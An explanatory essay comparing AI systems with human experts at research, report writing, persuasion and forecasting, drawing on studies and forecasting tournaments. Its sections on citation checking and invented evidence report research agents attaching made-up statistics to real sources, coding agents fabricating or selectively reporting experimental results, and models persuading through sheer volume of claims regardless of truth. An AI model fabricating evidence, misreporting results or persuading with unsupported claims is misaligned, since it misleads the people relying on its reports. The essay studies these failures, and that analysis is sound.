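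A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same system for four years. He had also shared unpublished drafts about it with Claude. If later versions of the model had learned from those drafts, the agents might have recognised Mestre's hypothesis instead of forming their own. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, describes striking overlaps, including that Mestre's team had analysed the same 2022 data a year earlier and had told Claude about it.

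Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them. Mestre conceded that coincidences happen, since people in the field do more or less the same things. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work. The overlap is weak evidence of copying, because anyone who noticed the repeats would have reason to look for data on their RNA. But Anthropic's report didn't include the exact prompts, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the agents had.

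If Anthropic's account is right, the agents took less than a day to find a pattern that a specialist had found more than a year earlier but not yet published. That would be a real achievement in proposing a hypothesis, but most of the work of testing it, by establishing what the enzymes do, remains to be done.

### What the companies report about their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic have far more experience of automated research than outsiders, but they measure it themselves. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics.

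OpenAI's AI research intern still needs a good deal of help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people also choose the research priorities, and several agents take on limited pieces of the work. This division of work resembles the study by Chen and colleagues more than the one by Kirgis and colleagues.

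Eleven days later Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which contains the widely quoted figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. The figure is based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the second-highest level, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached one of these two levels, and none had reached full autonomy.

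Anthropic derived the figure by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems assess AI-generated work. A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the ratings. But the figure measures how much of the work Claude does, and a person who has Claude run an experiment may still choose the hypothesis and interpret the result.

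An outside assessment has only partly helped. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research with unusual access and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes in *When AI Builds AI* that public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

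One of Anthropic's measures does test scientific judgment, by comparing a model's choice of next step in a research session with the choice the person made. According to gentic.news, which summarises Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If those figures are sound, the best model now usually picks a better single next step than Anthropic's researchers do.

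According to the same summary, people are better at choosing which problems matter and at seeing when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic has an incentive to emphasise what its models can do, and some of the team behind the two rejected papers are sceptical of such claims, but both groups identify much the same weakness. An agent can choose a series of sensible steps and still spend six days on the wrong project.

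## Can language models construct sound narratives?

Reviewers struggled to follow the prose of the two agents whose papers were rejected, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results. A report can also be clear and convincing but wrong. We therefore need three separate standards. An account is coherent if its parts fit together in a sensible order, persuasive if readers come to believe it, and supported if the evidence for each claim exists and justifies it.

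Suppose that the public-health officer gives her notes to a language model and gets this report back:

> On Friday morning the wholesaler's refrigerated van broke down, and the salad leaves stood at 19°C for four hours (delivery list). The *Salmonella* on them multiplied in the heat. The hospital laboratory later found the bacteria in the leaves (laboratory report). Of the 44 wedding guests who ate salad, 21 fell ill, compared with one of the 16 who ate none (telephone survey). The outbreak will end once the wholesaler repairs its van.

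The report is coherent because each event leads to the next, and persuasive because it gives an exact temperature, several sources and a simple remedy. But only one of its three sources, the telephone survey, supports the sentence that cites it. The delivery list shows only where the leaves went, and the laboratory tested patients, not leaves. The report is probably right that the leaves caused the outbreak, which makes its errors easier to miss. If the contamination began at the farm, the wholesaler could repair its van and still deliver leaves carrying *Salmonella*.

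### Checking claims against sources

Several companies offer "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on this kind of work. A program split each report into claims, matched them with their citations and fetched the cited pages. It then checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. A language model made the second and third judgments. These are the results for six of the models:

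| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

The sentence about the broken van would pass the first two checks and fail the third. A reader who clicks a few links and sees that they lead to sensible pages will therefore miss most of the errors.

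More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they combine too many passages.

The scoring may be too strict. A true claim failed if the cited page didn't mention it. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the citation wasn't meant to cover. Other tests have produced better scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search, on a set of questions that Onweller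 and colleagues also drew on. The error rate therefore depends heavily on the model and on how strictly someone checks.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces where errors enter a report. It studies three open-source systems in which searcher agents extract material from web pages, researcher agents combine it into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. For each faulty sentence, the method compares the orchestrator's text with the material it received. If the two match, the method repeats the comparison for the agent that supplied the material, and so on until it finds where the mistake entered. People who labelled 50 sentences by hand agreed with the method on 76% of them.

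In the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the cited sources supported 59% of the sentences that needed a citation, compared with 28% and 7% in the other two systems. AI-Q was good at extracting facts but much worse at combining them into an account. Only 4% of the passages it copied from a single document had faults, compared with 71% of the sentences in its researcher agents' notes, which combine several documents. The researcher agents ran on a smaller model than the orchestrator, which probably explains part of the difference. But most of the errors in the final report came from the orchestrator, which also combines material.

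Many of these errors were citation errors rather than invented claims. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were statements that went beyond anything the agent had received. If each faulty sentence contained one error, such statements would make up about 13% of the sentences that needed a citation (41% × 31%). In the weakest system, which ran entirely on a small model, nearly all the errors were such statements. It often attached an exact, made-up statistic to a real source.

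That system still scored about as well for overall quality as the second one, which had four times its share of supported sentences, so the quality score evidently measured something other than support. Hirsch and colleagues found the same when they told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information. On a larger set of questions, the share of supported sentences rose from about 65% to 70%, a gain not much larger than the uncertainty in either figure, and the quality score didn't change.

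### Comparisons with expert writers

Neither of those studies ran the same checks on reports by people, so they can't show whether people cite more accurately. Two other studies compared models' writing with experts' writing.

In *OpenScholar* (2024), experts compared language models' answers to questions about scientific literature with 108 answers written by other experts. They preferred GPT-4o's answers 31% of the time when it worked from memory, and 70% of the time when it used a system that searched a large collection of papers, mainly because these answers covered more and were well organised. Even a model from 2024 could therefore beat an expert at summarising research if it had access to the right papers. Summarising published findings is easier than conducting an investigation, however, because researchers have already worked out what the evidence means.

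Haque and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase tested a harder task, writing investment reports. They compared reports by four AI research agents from 2025 with reports by professional analysts on the same 25 companies. GPT-5 scored the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), after a trial in which it agreed with human experts on 80% of comparisons. One firm's analysts averaged 3.0 for coherence and 3.7 for analytical depth, while no agent scored above 2.2 for coherence or 3.0 for depth. The best agent, Google's, did about as well as the analysts at stating and justifying its assumptions.

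Depending on the agent, 11% to 34% of claims didn't appear in the sources cited for them. Google's agent had the highest overall quality score, but 17% of its claims were unsupported. OpenAI's had the lowest share of unsupported claims, at 11%, although it tied for the lowest quality score. A bank that chose an agent by how good its reports seemed would therefore have picked one that made unsupported claims more often than OpenAI's.

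The analysts also forecast companies' revenue much more accurately, with an average error of 11%, compared with 19% to 25% for the agents. Yet after six months, share prices had moved in the direction the analysts' buy and sell recommendations implied only 53% of the time, compared with 62% to 77% for the agents' recommendations. This suggests that a deeper and more coherent report can still give worse advice. But the result may not mean much, because the sample was small and the agents wrote their reports after the fact, under instructions to ignore later information.

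No published comparison appears to both test the newest models against expert writers and check both sides' sources. In *QUEST* (2026), for example, four people ranked reports on 100 questions without knowing which system had written them, and OpenAI's agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, came first. The judges considered readability, insight, coverage and whether the reports followed instructions, but not whether their claims were true.

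Research agents also scored particularly low on explaining what they had and hadn't covered in *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level reports. In the outbreak example, such a report would omit that nobody had tested the leaves. The reader would then be too confident in the report, even if every sentence in it were correct and properly cited.

### Agents that invent evidence

*Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, June 2026) describes a team of AI analysts built as a weekend project, and Dimyanoglu's answer to the title question is "Apparently Not". The agents were meant to apply structured analytic techniques, such as Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Automating these techniques would be very useful, because human analysts need training to use them and take a long time to work through them as a group.

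This was one practitioner's test, and a more carefully built system might do better. But gaps in the evidence are normal in intelligence work, and the structured methods offer no protection if a model fills those gaps with inventions. The officer's matrix sorts evidence by which explanations it contradicts, and it assumes the evidence is real. If an agent added an invented row saying that a cook had seen the waiter vomit into the salad, the matrix would favour the waiter as the explanation, even if every later step were done correctly.

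Agents have invented evidence in scientific writing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents produced made-up or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases its designers inspected. It also cites two 2026 case studies that point instead to selective reporting, where the agent reports real results but omits inconvenient ones. That might be progress, but selective reporting is harder to detect because every number in the paper is real. The size of the problem is uncertain. According to *Beyond fabrication*, nearly all the evidence comes from expert reviewers or a single model acting as judge, and no study has compared their verdicts, claim by claim, with labels from people who hadn't seen those verdicts.

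Real evidence can also mislead an agent. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) mentions a test in which research agents favoured evidence they had seen early or repeatedly. Intelligence analysts in the 1998 study by Patterson and colleagues similarly favoured the first articles they read. Repetition may be the bigger danger online. If ten websites copy the local newspaper's figure of forty sick guests, an agent may count ten sources instead of one.

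The research agents tested up to early 2026 don't support their claims reliably enough to be used unchecked. It's unclear whether they do worse than people with the same deadline. The comparison with investment analysts suggests that professionals write better-reasoned reports, but it used older agents.

### Help for intelligence analysts

Software designers have tried two ways of dividing the work between analyst and model. In the first, the model builds the account. Yousuf and colleagues describe intelligence analysis as gathering evidence, building an argument from it and writing the narrative. They gave GPT-4 and similar models a memory organized as trees. The system read reports one at a time, attached each new fact to the most closely related branch and wrote a short narrative for that branch. At the end, it treated the longest chain of events as the main plot.

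The trees helped with organisation. In the Sign of the Crescent case, the score for telling relevant reports from irrelevant ones rose from 0.65 with simple clustering to 0.81 with the trees, where 1 is perfect. But the models still missed the hidden story, so the researchers recommended using them to gather evidence and, once somebody had worked out the story, to write it up.

Huang, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Scaffolding*, reversed the roles by having the analyst write the narrative, sentence by sentence, while the software finds charts that bear on each sentence and records how the reasoning developed. A survey had suggested that this might help, since 44 of 48 people who regularly explore data at work said that their reasoning often went unrecorded. One interviewee usually remembered the conclusions of an analysis but not the reasoning behind them. In a trial with 20 people,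 the system led to broader exploration and to narratives that were easier to defend than those written with an ordinary AI assistant.

A US intelligence research programme called REASON also leaves the argument to the analyst. According to *LLMs to Fill the Void*, it points out relevant evidence the analyst has missed, including evidence against the favoured explanation, and compares the strengths of competing accounts. So a person has at least thought about each claim before it reaches a reader, but the programme does little to show whether the model could have written a sound account alone.

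### Persuading people

Models are much better at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with almost 7,000 people in Britain. In the first three, each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured how far people moved compared with others who had chatted about something unrelated:

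| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters were a strong comparison group. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

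In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21p.

Most of the models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models wrote almost 300 words at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

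Across the groups and models, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

If readers are about as likely to agree with a false account as with a true one, their agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is almost no evidence that the account is true. The researchers also assigned the position each model argued, and a model told to argue the opposite might well have persuaded people of that too.

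The two standards may even conflict. Listing more facts makes a model more persuasive, but Onweller and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be lower for companies whose models gave more citations. Training a model to please readers could therefore make its reports both more convincing and less reliable.

The persuasion results have limits. Participants couldn't easily check a claim in the middle of a conversation, whereas the reader of a written report can. Among people surveyed again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The persuaders were also strangers, so a trusted colleague might do better. But in short text conversations, models have been more persuasive than some of the best human persuaders.

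### Fiction and coherence

Fiction doesn't have to be factual, so it can show how well models write when accuracy doesn't matter. In the best-known blind comparison, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), graduates of creative writing programmes and leading chatbots imitated famous authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writers' passages when the chatbots were given only instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on individual authors' works, and expert readers preferred its passages, by a wide margin for style and a narrower one for quality.

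The reversal suggests that the flat style of ordinary chatbots comes partly from how companies train them and is not a fixed limit. But imitating an established author is easier than developing one's own style, and a 450-word passage needs little plot.

Longer stories require consistency, as does an investigator's narrative. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, inserted contradictions into existing stories and asked models to find them. The models of the time struggled, particularly with longer stories, and more reasoning didn't reliably help. The models also introduced new plot holes when they summarised stories or rewrote them in a modern setting. These models are now old, and the detective-game scores reported by Leelawat and Griffin rose quickly over 2025, so newer models may well be better at this.

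Models also tend to tell the same stories. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2024) had models continue a story many times. The same plot elements kept returning, which seldom happened with plots by human writers. Different models give similar answers too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers were versions of two metaphors, time as a river and time as a weaver.

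This similarity makes fiction dull, but it could be dangerous in an investigation. If three analysts are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will all be wrong in about 3% of cases. Three equally accurate models that always tell the same story will all be wrong in 30% of cases, and their agreement will look like confirmation. It is less clear how similar models' accounts of real evidence are, since a factual question has fewer good answers than a request for a metaphor.

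Models can write as coherently as trained writers over a page or so, at least after fine-tuning. People seem to do better over longer texts, both in the plot-hole tests and in the investment reports, but nearly all of that evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier.

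## What do forecasting tournaments show?

A forecast is easier to check than an account of past events because it comes with a date. A persuasive account can take years to verify, if anyone ever verifies it. Making a good forecast takes much of the same work as constructing a good account. Someone who wants to know whether a government will fall by June has to collect the relevant news, think of the ways it might fall or survive, and judge how likely each is.

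A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. Suppose the public-health officer gives a 68% chance that the laboratory will find *Salmonella* in the salad leaves. If it does, she scores (0.68 − 1)² = 0.10, and if it doesn't, she scores 0.68² = 0.46. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

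The score discourages exaggeration. If 68% is the right probability, the officer can expect to score 0.68 × 0.10 + 0.32 × 0.46 ≈ 0.22. If she claimed 95% to sound more decisive, she could expect 0.29, which is worse than always answering 50%.

### Ahead of the crowd, behind the experts

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave twelve models 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, along with summaries of recent news. The questions were from the second half of 2024, after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a Brier score of 0.135 (lower is better). Human crowds scored 0.149 in one earlier study and 0.121 in another, but on different questions, which may have been easier or harder. Metaculus also paid some of its most successful forecasters to answer part of the same set, and they did significantly better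 than the models.

Lu also had the models give their forecasts as stories, by writing a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event on the day the answer came out. With the same news articles, o3's score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. This may be because writing a story made the model commit to one outcome instead of considering several.

People disagreed widely about how long top forecasters would stay ahead of language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* cites a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver guessed that models would need 10 to 15 years to match them, while the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one to two years.

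### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The same institute runs ForecastBench, which compares models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Half of its questions come from databases and ask, for example, whether a share price will rise by a certain date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Comparing it with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap like the one observed would often occur by chance between equally accurate forecasters.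 Parity is therefore plausible, but the result doesn't rule out a real difference in accuracy.

The superforecasters' predictions are also old, dating from July 2024. The institute uses statistics to compare them with those of systems that answered later questions. It acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts, while those in the benchmark worked largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is reasonable because the benchmark tested these people without some of their usual methods.

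ForecastBench's results are also harder to interpret because it tells forecasters the current market price for its market questions. A price of 36 cents on a contract that pays a dollar means traders think the event has about a 36% chance, so a model can do fairly well by repeating that estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, calculates how well, using ForecastBench's Brier Index. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for difficulty. Higher scores are better, and always answering 50% scores about 50.

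| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The basic models were hardly better than a coin flip without the market price. They did better when given the price, but would have scored higher by copying it exactly. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Most of a typical model's score on these questions therefore comes from the people whose bets set the price. But the superforecasters also saw the prices, so the last two rows are a fair comparison of how much each added, except that the questions differed.

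Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to its output, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have beaten the market on such decisions. Analysts have no market price to start from when nobody is betting on their question.

### The July 2026 estimate

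Metaculus runs its own comparisons on questions about future events. One of them scores well-known models with a standard prompt, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-4o gets 0 and the site's professional forecasters get about 36. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander used these scores to estimate when the best AI systems would catch up, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He extended the models' trend to July and added nine months of progress, because specialised systems use scaffolds that the standard test leaves out. That put the best systems at about 31. Models were gaining 0.9 points a month, so the remaining time was:

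(36 − 31) / 0.9 ≈ 5.6 months

Parity would then arrive around January 2027. That date depends heavily on the allowance for scaffolds, which comes from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research. In a tournament in autumn 2025, the five best scaffolded systems beat a plain version of the model by 5 to 11 points per question. Nine months of progress adds about 8 points. If scaffolds add only 5 points, the wait becomes nine months, and if they add 11, it becomes just over two months.

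The calculation also assumes that progress continues in a straight line. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported projections that plain models could pass its community of forecasters by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. In May the models were still slightly behind the community, so the April projection was slightly too early.

### A bot wins the Metaculus Cup

People and bots (automated forecasters) also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus forecasters then estimated a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup and a 95% chance that a bot would win a Cup before 2030.

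A bot won the summer Cup on 5 September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that it was the first AI system to win a seasonal Cup, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the bot in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of data and computing. It finished ahead of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

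Luck plays a large part in a contest of this length. Lu cites a calculation that in a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster with a 6.5% disadvantage would beat a perfect one 24% of the time. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is usually both good and lucky. Preseen's bot was third in spring but 40th partway through the summer. The people who enter may not be the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, describes such successes as more like exhibition results than the results of strict head-to-head contests.

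Metaculus also runs a stricter contest, in which a team of its professionals and a team of the best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest scores in December. Zero would mean that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
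| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference was far from significant (p = 0.935), but the p-value implies an uncertainty of roughly six points either way, so the test could have missed a modest lead for either team. The professionals' advantage grew in the first half of 2025 and had nearly gone by spring 2026, though each season had different questions. Alexander's estimate of parity by January may therefore prove too cautious, but the data are too imprecise to distinguish a tie from a small remaining gap.

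Four of the ten individual professionals still finished above every bot in the summer contest, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Only the best bots reached parity, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1. These results are nonetheless strong evidence that the best systems forecast about as well as top people on questions that resolve within a few months.

### Why the bots do well

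A bot could match human forecasters by reading more, even if it weighed evidence less well. Telling the Future argues that models' judgment is generally worse than people's but that thorough research can often replace judgment. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. Few people would spend that long on a single question. If this is how the bots win, their scores are better evidence of skill at gathering information than at the later steps of sensemaking.

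*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) provides evidence about the separate steps. Its scaffold, BLF, makes a model keep a "belief state", a short structured record of a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. The probability starts at 50%. At each step the model chooses an action, such as a search, and rewrites the record to reflect what it has found so far. It stops when it is ready to submit a forecast or after ten steps.

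One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model found that the site used fixed maps rather than Google's, which made a quick change less likely. It recorded this as evidence and lowered its probability. Other runs reached quite different probabilities, so BLF makes five attempts and averages their log odds. For example, forecasts of 50% and 90% correspond to odds of 1 and 9, and averaging the logs of these gives odds of 3, or 75%.

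Murphy removed or replaced parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Change to BLF | Effect on Brier Index |
|---|---|
| No search | −4.6 |
| One batch of searches, then reasoning | −3.8 |
| No belief state | −3.0 |
| A weaker model, Kimi | −3.0 |

Removing the belief state hurt performance about two-thirds as much as removing search, even though the model could still search. Forecasting therefore depends on organising evidence as well as finding it, and this model did better when it had to organise the evidence explicitly. Simply telling a model to be Bayesian may not have the same effect. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did worse than others in two small experiments.

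BLF scored 71.0 overall, almost the same as the superforecasters' 70.9, but on different questions. Murphy tested it on 400 questions whose answers were already known, and tried to block any information from after the forecast date. An audit found that 1.5% had slipped through. This rate is low, but *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims of parity based on past events, because earlier ones didn't hold up reliably on live questions.

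### Is there a ceiling near human level?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that models won't clearly outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

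The Brier score makes the argument easy to state. If an event has a true probability of q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Nobody can reduce the first term. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. If good human forecasters are usually this close to the true probability, even a perfect machine would score only slightly better.

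But the true probability in this formula depends on what the forecaster could know. Before anyone tests the salad leaves, the best possible estimate may be 68%, and after a reliable test it is close to 0% or 100%. Models that read far more than people might therefore lower a limit that looks fixed. They can't collect every kind of evidence, though, and some events may be unpredictable however much anyone reads.

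In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses the evidence for a ceiling on forecasting accuracy. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, points out that the markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, for example by capping what teams can spend on salaries. The markets' gain on sports was also half the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that models will eventually forecast far better than the best people.

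Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction would be fairly refuted only if models clearly beat trained teams on live geopolitical questions over several seasons, with the teams free to discuss, update their forecasts and use ordinary software. One Cup win isn't enough. Trading profits aren't enough either, even though one of Preseen's founders turned $35 into about $1.9 million on a prediction market in seven months, because a bot can find mispriced bets in hundreds of markets every week and so may earn more than a person who is just as accurate. The near ties of 2026 fit the prediction, but they would also occur if models were in the process of overtaking people. Alexander expects a good indication within a year of his July post and a decisive answer within two.

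### Who chooses the question?

In all these contests, the organizers supply the question, and coming up with the question can be the hardest part of an investigation. Suppose the question was whether the laboratory would find *Salmonella* in the wholesaler's leaves by Friday. Whoever wrote it had already thought of the leaves. If the question had instead been whether inspectors would find that the hotel had undercooked the chicken, a good forecaster could have answered "probably not" without considering the salad. Both forecasts might earn excellent scores, but only the one about the leaves would help the officer stop the outbreak.

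The tournament sets the subject of each question, what counts as a yes and when the question resolves, though Cassi's system still has to decide which smaller questions to investigate. The tournament also favours events that resolve soon. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge in forecasts that look years ahead, though competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

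Developers have begun to let models write forecasting questions as well as answer them. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can write their own questions and assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. Mantic gives a large American firm likely scenarios for regulation in the firm's industry. Shevlane is describing a product his company sells, and no published test appears to compare the questions that models choose with those that experienced analysts choose. Outcomes can't show whether a question was worth asking, because even a trivial question can have a clear answer. Researchers could instead ask people facing a decision to rank questions from both sources without knowing who wrote them.

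An analyst also needs forecasts that are consistent with each other. Suppose a model estimates a 68% chance that the leaves are contaminated, and a 60% chance of new cases next week if they are and 10% if they aren't. The overall chance of new cases must be 0.68 × 60% + 0.32 × 10%, or 44%. If its estimate is 25% when someone asks for the overall chance separately, at least one of its forecasts is wrong, and the analyst can tell this before knowing whether new cases occur.

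Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought models had since improved but were probably still behind top superforecasters. They were preparing a new test.

Even with accurate conditional forecasts, the officer may not know what to do. She is more likely to close a kitchen when many people are already ill, so a closure may well predict more cases even if it prevents some. Alexander suggests that a model could get closer to the causal effect by adding other relevant conditions, such as how many people were ill beforehand. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast but feasible for a model. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody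 has published a study of how well it works.

The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to study the problem. Researchers can replay a saved game many times with one decision changed, so they can measure both what usually follows a decision and what the decision causes. Real societies are harder to predict than the game, but the experiment could show whether a model that forecasts well can also distinguish between the two.

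## Do language models lack something these tasks require?

A model that scores as well as a person at forecasting may still reach its answers in a different way. Some psychologists and management scholars argue that models lack an ability that people have, and that this will limit them however well they do on current tests. Others make a different claim, that models don't really understand or think.

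Only claims about performance bear directly on whether models have reached parity with people. If a model handled a hundred outbreaks as well as the best public-health officers, with equally good tables, probabilities and reports, it would have reached parity even if critics were right that it understood nothing about food poisoning.

Understanding, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell defines it, does affect performance. In Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, she says its core is being reliable in a new situation. She and Martha Lewis tested this with letter puzzles. If abcd becomes abce, then ijkl should become ijkm. People and models almost always got this right. Mitchell and Lewis then changed the alphabet, for example by swapping b and u. In that alphabet qrst should become qrsb, because b now follows t. People still did well,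 but the GPT models available in early 2024 usually failed.

Those models are too old for the result to reveal much about current ones. The method is still useful because it measures how much worse someone does when a familiar kind of problem looks strange:

Extra drop = (model's familiar score − model's unfamiliar score) − (people's familiar score − people's unfamiliar score)

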